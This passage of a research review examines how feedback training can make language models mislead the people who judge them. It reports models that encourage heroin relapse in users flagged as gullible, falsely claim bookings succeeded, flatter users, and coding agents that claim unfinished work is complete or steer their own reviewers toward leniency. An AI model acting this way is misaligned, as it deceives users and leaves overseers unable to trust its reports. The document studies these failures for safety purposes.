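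$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The index uses the probability *p* that the model gives to a statement when the researchers ask about it in a direct yes-or-no question. The average of *p* is μ₁ over statements the model asserts to the customer and μ₀ over those it denies. The standard deviation of *p* is σ_p, and *q* is the share of statements the model asserts. These four values give *r*, the correlation between the model's estimates and its claims.

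The index is 0 if claims follow estimates perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It is also 0 for a model that always asserts the opposite of its estimate, so a low index indicates honesty only when *r* is positive.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to half the statements and 0.1 to the rest. If it asserts only the likely ones, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it learns to assert four-fifths of the unlikely ones as well, *r* falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, even though its probability estimates haven't changed.

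Something similar seems to have happened in the shop. The index rose by 0.285 after training (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The model's estimates deteriorated less than its statements did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

This conclusion is reasonable, but the direct question mostly tests whether the model can still read a table in its prompt. It doesn't show that the model worked out the answer before telling the customer something else. The researchers also acknowledge that probabilities taken from a model's first output token may not fully capture its uncertainty.

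### Misleading without a false statement

An assistant can mislead a customer without saying anything false. The study counted four forms of bullshit, and all four became more common after training. The increases below appear to be in percentage points. The second set of scenarios covers 100 assistant roles, such as financial adviser or car salesperson.

| Form | Meaning | Shop | Other assistant roles | Political questions |
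|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids commitment | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

In one example, a customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant correctly named a $302 model. After training, it recommended a $268 model, saying it "may meet your requirement" and praising its value. It left out that the filter type was unspecified and that the machine was heavy and noisy.

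After training, paltering was also the form most closely linked to bad purchases. The researchers scored each outcome from −1, for a product that failed the requirement, through 0, for buying nothing, to 1, for the cheapest product that met it. When answers contained paltering, outcomes were 0.49 points worse before training and 0.89 points worse afterwards. With unverified claims, they were 0.58 points worse before and 0.53 points worse afterwards. The difference between the two forms was significant only after training. Weasel words had a small harmful association before training and none afterwards. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect assistants paltering most when no good product is available.

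The counts are shaky because people hardly agree on what belongs in each category. A language model did the labelling, and Liang and colleagues compared its labels with those of ten people for each form in 30 scenarios. Agreement among the people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The model matched the majority 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and always did when at least eight of the ten people agreed. Other participants, who read the model's reasoning first, accepted its labels 89 to 96 per cent of the time, but perhaps only because the reasoning swayed them. The false claims about features are firmer evidence, because the researchers could check them against a product table.

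### Real customers in the same shop

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to shop with help from two trained versions of Llama 3. The participants chose from a few set questions and read answers generated in advance. Those who used the assistant trained on immediate satisfaction rated it 3.74 out of 5 at first, but 2.65 after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Their average outcome was −0.16, worse than buying nothing, and the regret rate was 64 per cent.

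So the assistant misled real people as well as simulated ones. It is less clear that real people's feedback would have trained it to do so. The other assistant, which had learned from feedback given after simulated consequences, served its customers much better, with an average outcome of 0.43. Its initial rating was 3.69, only 0.05 points below the misleading assistant's, while individual ratings typically varied by about a point. This suggests that these people's immediate ratings would have rewarded the misleading assistant only slightly more. The comparison is indirect, since the two assistants may have differed in style as well as honesty, and the study didn't include an untrained assistant.

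### When a few users reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, using Llama 3 8B. In each round, the model talked to simulated users and another model rated its answers from 1 to 10 as the user might. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations served as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid. The researchers then repeated the process with the updated model, in four kinds of conversation:

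- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to heroin, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error message. The model learned to claim success, to talk users out of the booking, or to carry on as if it had not tried.
- **Advice:** users were unsure about a risky action, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
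- **Politics:** the model learned to agree with users' opinions, however extreme.

The starting model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations, apart from some of the advice it gave. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The researchers also trained Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and concluded that such strategies emerge in a variety of safety-trained models.

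Only the booking and advice cases involve hiding something from the user. In the therapy and politics cases, users saw the whole answer and liked it, so the model was sycophantic without deflecting scrutiny.

In a second version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model had notes that described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. After training, it encouraged harmful behaviour in the first group and gave the others appropriate advice. In one example, a restaurant owner had been shouting at his staff. The model offered to help him explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as willing to do so, but told him to shout more when they described him as believing that the chatbot was infallible.

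The covariance formula makes this less surprising, because it applies to each prompt separately. Disapproval from most users makes harmful answers to their prompts less likely, while approval from a few makes harmful answers to theirs more likely. The model only needs some text that predicts how the user will react. A follow-up used equal numbers of both kinds of user, and the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model still learned the harmful behaviour, even faster than before, so it didn't need the idea of a gullible person.

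Weaker clues made the model less accurate at singling out susceptible users. When users' opening messages differed subtly or not at all, but the model had a second exchange to learn from, about 75 per cent of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, as were 20 per cent of those with other users.

The researchers then tried to stop the harm by having GPT-4o-mini remove bad conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, it could stop the model from learning to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage the booking instead. For example, a user who wanted a film festival pass had mentioned that reading subtitles might be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. The filter tended to miss this behaviour, so training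 favoured it. In the therapy setting, mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data.

The model trained with a user group in which 2 per cent were susceptible scored about the same as the starting model on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. Exploratory training on conversations of up to ten turns didn't produce significantly more harm than training on one or two turns. Williams and colleagues attribute this to an unstable training method.

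### What simulated users leave open

The susceptible users in the therapy setting gave positive feedback only when the model endorsed the harmful act they were considering. This experiment rewards the bad behaviour directly, so it cannot show that ordinary feedback would produce it. The advice setting comes close to rewarding bad behaviour directly too, because risky actions consistently turned out well and left users in a good mood. The booking setting is less contrived, since users disliked hearing about an error, but it is still artificial because the tool failed every time.

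Williams and colleagues accept that measuring how often this happens would require experiments in real use. They argue that even a small minority of users who reward harmful answers would be enough for it to occur. That is plausible, but the model must also be able to recognise those users. A product that remembers past conversations might let it do so. Paid annotators usually reveal nothing about themselves, so a model trained on their judgements can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

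Real evaluators are also inconsistent in ways that a simulated user may not reproduce. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback and found that the inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. A simulation with consistent preferences could therefore exaggerate the pressure towards a behaviour or miss it.

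### Does preference training make models overconfident?

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error:

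$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here *n*_m is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of answers from a standard test set and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2". When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even if the answer was the worse one in its original pair. The researchers also compared two public models before and after preference training, and found that the trained versions reported high confidence more often on common-sense questions.

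These findings suggest that preference training should worsen calibration, and Leng and colleagues summarise their training runs that way, but their detailed results are less consistent. They tested each model on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 12 comparisons. With Llama 3 8B, ordinary training lowered the calibration error in 9 of the 12 and raised accuracy in 10. With Mistral 7B, the error rose in five of the six comparisons without step-by-step reasoning, but never by more than 0.02.

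The researchers also ran a version in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model scored the stated confidence too. In this version, the error rose above its starting level in 9 of the 12 Llama comparisons. The table gives the errors for Llama without step-by-step reasoning. The last column shows the errors when the researchers had first trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones.

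| Questions | Before training | Ordinary training | Stated confidence also scored | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
| Science | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 |

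This contrast fits the earlier point that selection needs variation. A reward model may favour high confidence scores, but training can hardly reinforce them if the answers it rates don't contain any. The bias may have done so little damage in ordinary training because the prompts didn't ask for scores.

A model's calibration error can fall without its confidence becoming more useful. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, ordinary training cut Llama's error from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55 to 74 per cent. Those figures fit a model whose stated confidence stayed near 100 per cent while it got more answers right. Llama's confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

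In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) later tried to damage calibration on purpose by training Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it. Confident wording increased the reward by up to 0.5. Because the training directly rewarded sycophancy and overconfidence, the experiment could not have shown that either arises without being deliberately rewarded.

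Despite the paper's title, calibration didn't collapse. Calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.38), and accuracy barely changed, from 55.6 to 54.9 per cent. Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training, since before training it had already corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The test may also have missed the effect, because the reward encouraged confident wording but the test used the probabilities the model gave to four multiple-choice options. As in the shop, a model's claims might change while its estimates stay much the same.

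### How the designs compare

The experiments differ in who supplied the reward, who could see the truth, what the reward favoured, and the size of the model.

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Who could see the truth | What the reward favoured | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Reward models trained on real people's judgements | Usually neither the policy nor the reward model | Convincing answers, with most of the story missing | 7 billion |
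| Wen and colleagues, programming | Automatic tests imitating hurried people | The policy could solve some problems; the reward used two tests | Passing simple tests | 7 billion |
| Repaired reading task | A reward model | Both the policy and the reward model | Answers supported by the story | 8 billion |
| Liang and colleagues, shop | Simulated customers | The assistant, unless a feature was unspecified | Satisfaction before the outcome was known | 7 and 8 billion |
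| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | In the booking case, only the assistant | Approval from users designed to be exploitable | 2 to 27 billion |
| Leng and colleagues, ordinary training | Reward models trained on preference data | The policy, where it knew the answer; the reward model had no answer key | Ordinary preferences | 7 and 8 billion |
| Sahoo | An automatic rule | The policy, where it knew the answer | Agreement with wrong answers, and confident wording | 8 billion |

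The shopping and booking assistants both had the facts, but training still taught them to mislead users who did not. In the repaired reading task, both the policy and the reward model had access to the story, and training made the policy more accurate. The tasks differ in many other ways, but this contrast is consistent with the theory that a reward can favour true answers over convincing ones only if the person or model supplying it can tell them apart.

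The clearest harms also come from the more artificial rewards. Leng and colleagues' ordinary training is the closest of these designs to standard practice, and with Llama it mostly raised accuracy and lowered calibration error. However, they used questions with short, checkable answers and did not test whether the remaining errors had become harder for people to spot.

None of these experiments trained a model with more than 27 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how the effect changes with scale. More capable models know more correct answers, so training has more of them to reinforce. But more knowledge would not have helped in the shop experiment, where an 8-billion-parameter model could already read the product table and gained approval by contradicting it.

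## Has it happened in deployed systems?

Similar behaviour has appeared in commercial models, although they are much larger than the ones in these experiments and their developers test them before release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and suspected that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. In 2026 researchers compared coding agents' reports with logs of their work and found that the reports were often overstated. In both cases the evidence for the behaviour is better than the evidence for its cause, because outsiders cannot repeat a commercial model's training with one reward removed.

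### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

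Changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. In a made-up example, sycophantic answers score 0.2 points lower than other answers on the primary signal but 0.5 points higher on clicks. If clicks have 20 per cent of the weight, sycophantic answers score 0.06 points lower overall. At 40 per cent they score 0.08 points higher, and training starts to favour them. If clicks start with no weight, two changes that each add 20 percentage points could pass separate tests but together bring the weight to 40 per cent.

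OpenAI tested the update before launch, but none of its evaluations tracked sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions on a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval was therefore both a reward in training and a reason to release the result.

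By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI established that it had added the clicks as a reward, that users in the A/B test liked the result, and that the released model was sycophantic. Neither post shows how much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy. The posts don't give the weight of the new reward or report a training run without it, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

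User feedback is the most likely single contributor to the model's new behaviour, though OpenAI combined it with other changes. Other causes explain the behaviour less well. The previous version behaved better, so the model did not lack the ability. New instructions reduced the harm, but OpenAI did not name the old ones as a cause. OpenAI had also been adjusting the model's default personality to feel more intuitive, so some of the warmth may have been deliberate.

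The case is good evidence of sycophancy, but not of answers escaping scrutiny. Users may have clicked thumbs-up just because they enjoyed being agreed with, and OpenAI published no data on whether users checked answers less.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give long-term satisfaction more weight, and block launches over problems such as deception even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another use for feedback, a test of whether a new model repeats factual errors that users had flagged in past conversations. The test can't include errors that users missed.

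### Agents that report on their own work

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running tests, and then reports what it did. The person who set the task may read little besides that report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that agents mentioned about one in eleven of their actions in their reports. The share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader could not use it to tell which sessions would need correcting.

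Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes such failures in Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often stopped early on large tasks and claimed to have finished. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to an asynchronous design, which lets it switch between jobs while waiting. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

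Sometimes the models did mention a problem, but in a place where a reader could easily miss it. A limitations section might list missing work without making clear that the model had simply skipped part of the task.

Greenblatt also used other AI models as reviewers. They gave a reasonable picture of straightforward cases, but they sometimes believed write-ups that made failed work look successful. This occasionally happened even when they had been told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Such write-ups lower the chance that a check finds an error (*d*). When the agents launched reviewers themselves, they sometimes wrote instructions that made the reviews less critical, which reduces the checking itself.

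The models tended to skip the harder parts of a task, especially where a reader could not immediately tell whether they had finished. They usually admitted the gap when asked, which suggests that they could recognise it, although the question may have prompted them to check something they had not considered. Greenblatt hypothesises that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that looked complete. Greenblatt suspects learned habits more than deliberate deception, but separate evidence is needed to settle that question.

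These are one user's impressions, and Greenblatt says the use was unusual. The tasks were very difficult and often outside ordinary software engineering, and the agents ran for a long time without supervision. Greenblatt expects the problems to be much rarer when a person works closely with a model on typical programming.

### What the logs show

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested the behaviour on more ordinary tasks. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service, and to report what their review had covered. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

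In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The table shows what some of the models reported in those incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs with an unread file | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
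| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| All 12 models | 67.9% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The false claims could have given users misplaced confidence in the files. The researchers had planted defects in them, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (77 per cent), but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

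The rates don't apply to ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and complicated partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

Reports from real projects contain false claims too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the preceding logs and found that 37 per cent contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. The developers had agreed to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user's challenge, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), but the project had merged the pull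 request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix.

It's harder to say whether the problem is growing. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 real sessions and looked for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its work in 22.6 per cent of these episodes. That share rose over time, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so false reports may not have become more frequent. The rise in share was also not statistically significant within either of the two types of coding tool. The analysis also misses false reports that developers didn't notice.

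### Is feedback the cause?

Some false reports are probably honest mistakes. An agent usually stops when it believes it has succeeded, so even an honest agent's mistakes will mostly be premature claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Training that rewards apparent success would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary overoptimism. A claim to have read an unopened file is harder to explain as an honest mistake, because the agent's context contains a record of what it opened.

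Lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern well either. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer tasks. The stronger one completed 290 and never declared a failure, presenting 64 of its 71 failures as successes. The weaker one completed 113 and declared failure 142 times. The two models come from different developers, so the difference may reflect their training more than their ability. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no clear relationship between capability and misleading reports of incomplete work.

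Instructions and product changes can also make an agent do less than it should. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports on an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions by a director at the chip company AMD, who concluded that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic traced the problem to several programming faults, one of which came from a change meant to shorten the model's answers. System prompts can also directly ask a model to assert known falsehoods, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 complied with such requests more often than other recent Claude models did.

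The most direct evidence that feedback contributes to misleading answers comes from developers. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, a 2025 model, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for honestly admitting failure. But the GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the reader in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete file reviews. The new training may have reduced misleading answers on impossible tasks but not on long, feasible ones.

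Yang and colleagues cite a clearer case of automated feedback. Qwen-AgentWorld includes a model that learned to predict what a computer would return after each of an agent's actions. During training, the model began adding assurances of success to its predictions. AI judges gave these predictions higher scores, even though they were no more accurate than before. The result shows that training against an AI judge can reward claims of success instead of actual success, although this model was not reporting on its own work to a user.

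AI judges are often poor at catching false claims. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five judges on records of simulated customer-service tasks. None scored above 0.65 at identifying false successes, where guessing would score 0.5. They relied on signs such as confident closing language. If developers use similar judges in training, they will reward agents for closing confidently whether or not they succeed. But some judges resist cruder tricks. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which a fixed persuasive reply, with no information about the task, won less than 1 per cent of comparisons.

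In Advani's results, agents claimed success in 45 to 48 per cent of their failures where only the agent could act on the system, but in 3 per cent where the user could act on it too. This fits the idea that false claims are more common when the user can't see what happened, though the tasks differed in other ways.

Training could also produce false reports even if no grader was ever fooled. Smyth and colleagues point out that if training tasks were easy enough, agents would always have done the work they reported. The reward would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and false reports would appear only on longer or more tedious tasks. Better graders alone would then help little, because the training data would contain no false claims for them to catch.

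For coding agents, feedback is a plausible but unproven cause. Much of that feedback is probably automated, since running tests and AI judges costs far less than paying people to read logs. Tang and colleagues also suggest that current rewards favour correct code and completion over honest reporting, but they can't test this with their data.

### Have newer models improved?

In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that within a year the problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about 45 per cent that they would virtually disappear. The forecast is for tasks that push future models as close to their limits as Greenblatt's tasks pushed Opus 4.6. Greenblatt expected the behaviour to persist on tasks that even experts find very hard to judge.

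OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest progress over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention it. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 real coding tasks inside OpenAI, milder problems, which include overclaimed success, fell from 19.5 to 13.6 per cent of tasks.

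The simulation may overstate the improvement, because Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also changed everything from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether better grading was responsible. These tests only partly address Greenblatt's forecast, which concerns the hardest work a model can attempt.

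### Choosing between models by approval

Developers can also select for approval without training on it, by building several versions of a model and releasing the one that people like best. OpenAI's A/B test influenced its launch decision in this way. Public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes, such as Chatbot Arena, let developers make similar choices on a larger scale. Picking the best of *N* versions by votes is best-of-*N* sampling applied to models instead of answers.

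The Chatbot Arena data described earlier give a rough idea of how much agreeing with users could help a model. One answer agreed with the user more than the other in 48 per cent of comparisons, and the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of these. If two versions of a model were otherwise equal, the version that was more agreeable in all of those comparisons would win about 54 per cent of votes overall. That is a lead of about 30 points on a chess-style rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A real version would probably gain less, since it would not always be the more agreeable.

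A leaderboard can correct for a feature of style by adding it to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r(A) - r(B) + \gamma\,\big(s(A) - s(B)\big)$$

Here *s* measures the feature, such as an answer's length, and γ is its average effect on votes. The scores *r* rank the models as if their answers were equally long. But the correction removes the advantage of length whether the extra words informed voters or misled them. It also works only for features someone has measured, and unwarranted confidence is much harder to measure than length.

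Correcting scores for answer length can change which model looks best. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, uses written criteria instead of votes. Longer answers have more chances to meet those criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length.

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
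| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5, the oldest of the three models, has the highest raw score but the lowest adjusted score. A developer choosing by raw score would have preferred it, perhaps only because it wrote more.

Leaderboard votes are human feedback, but they affect deployed models only if developers act on them. Outsiders can rarely see whether developers do this, because companies have little reason to publish the versions they rejected.

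## Does the model have to intend anything?

Training can make a model's answers harder to check even if nothing in the model represents a person checking them. Selecting for approval is enough, whether developers train on approval or just release the version people like best. Some models may also deflect scrutiny on purpose. In a 2026 test, a partly trained OpenAI model behaved very differently depending on what it had learned about its grader's preferences. But its training relied on automated graders, so the result is only indirect evidence about human feedback.

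### What intent would require

To deflect scrutiny on purpose, a model would have to represent its evaluator and have an aim about what that evaluator comes to believe, and its behaviour would have to depend on both. Such a model would tell the saver they are "definitely" ahead because it expects the reader to skip the sum, and would write something else if it expected a reader who always does the sum. A model can also use the word out of learned habit, because similar answers scored well in the past.

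Researchers can't directly read a model's aims, so some define intention by whether an agent would choose differently if an outcome were guaranteed anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it.

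In a simplified form of their definition, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome *Y* if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{\,Y = Y_\pi}\big]$$

Here *U* is the agent's utility, and the right-hand side is the utility the alternative would have if *Y* turned out as it does under π. The full definition lets an agent intend several outcomes at once, but excludes any that aren't needed to make the alternative as good as π.

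In the earlier worked example, evaluators approved 70 per cent of wrong answers with an assured tone and 40 per cent of those without it. A model that wanted only approval would have no reason to sound assured if evaluators checked its plain answers as rarely as its assured ones, because they would approve 70 per cent of the wrong ones either way. By this definition, such a model sounds assured in order to reduce checking. But the approval rates would be the same for a model that wanted nothing. They show what training rewards, but finding out what the model intends requires a test on the trained model.

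Ward and colleagues propose testing for intention by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They apply this test to an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin.

They also tried the test on GPT-4. It told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user an ambulance. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look more dangerous, but by the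 test's logic, the refusal means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Likewise, a model that drops its assured tone after learning that nobody will check its answer might not have wanted to avoid a check.

### Deception with and without intention

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception from an earlier paper by Ward and others, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. One agent deceives another about a statement if:

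1. it intentionally causes the other agent's decision;
2. the other agent believes the statement, and the statement is false;
3. it does not believe the statement itself.

They illustrate this with a game. A signaller is strong 90 per cent of the time and weak otherwise, and its opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The opponent sees only whether the signaller defends or retreats. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak.

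A weak signaller that defends passes for strong and gets 2 points, while one that retreats is attacked and gets 1. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would do better to retreat and get 3. So it defends to prevent an attack, and its behaviour counts as deception.

Belief is also defined by behaviour here. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. If a model works out the savings sum wrongly but would have changed its answer had it found the mistake, it believes its answer and has made an honest error. If it would have said "definitely ahead" whatever the sum showed, it does not believe its answer. The user is misled in both cases. The second counts as deception if the model intended to influence the user's decision.

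*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls this definition functional because it relies on observable behaviour rather than internal mental states. The definition still requires the behaviour to respond in the right way to changes in the situation. Accounts based on animal signals require less. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition because researchers still disagree about whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, requires only that a signal lead the receiver to form a false belief and act on it in a way that benefits the signaller.

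A stick insect deceives predators in this sense without doing anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale from research on animals, with the insect at the bottom:

- **Passive deception** is a fixed feature, such as camouflage.
- **Conditioned deception** is a response to a cue. An opossum plays dead when threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has led to playing in the garden.
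- **Tactical deception** depends on the effect that an action will have on someone's mind, as when a poker player bluffs.

Smith and colleagues suggest telling a dog that whines out of conditioning from one that whines as a tactic by watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a routine rather than formed a view of what its owner believes.

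On a functional account, an assured wrong answer can be deceptive even if it is as automatic as an opossum playing dead. The benefit is reward, which makes an assured tone more common, much as hand weeding made barnyard grass look more like rice. But it matters why the tone earned reward. If evaluators rewarded it because it led them to miss errors, it spread by misleading them. If they rewarded it because they enjoyed it, or because assured answers were usually right, it spread for another reason, though it may still mislead someone.

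By this standard, the tangled programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment weren't deceptive signals, because their reward came from automatic tests, whose results don't depend on how readable the code is.

### Indifference to the truth

Harry Frankfurt, whose concept of bullshit inspired the Bullshit Index, argued that a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that training on human feedback produces bullshit because it rewards the impression of reliability rather than evidence. On this view, training can produce bullshit without anyone bullshitting, as long as it rewards convincing assertions regardless of their accuracy.

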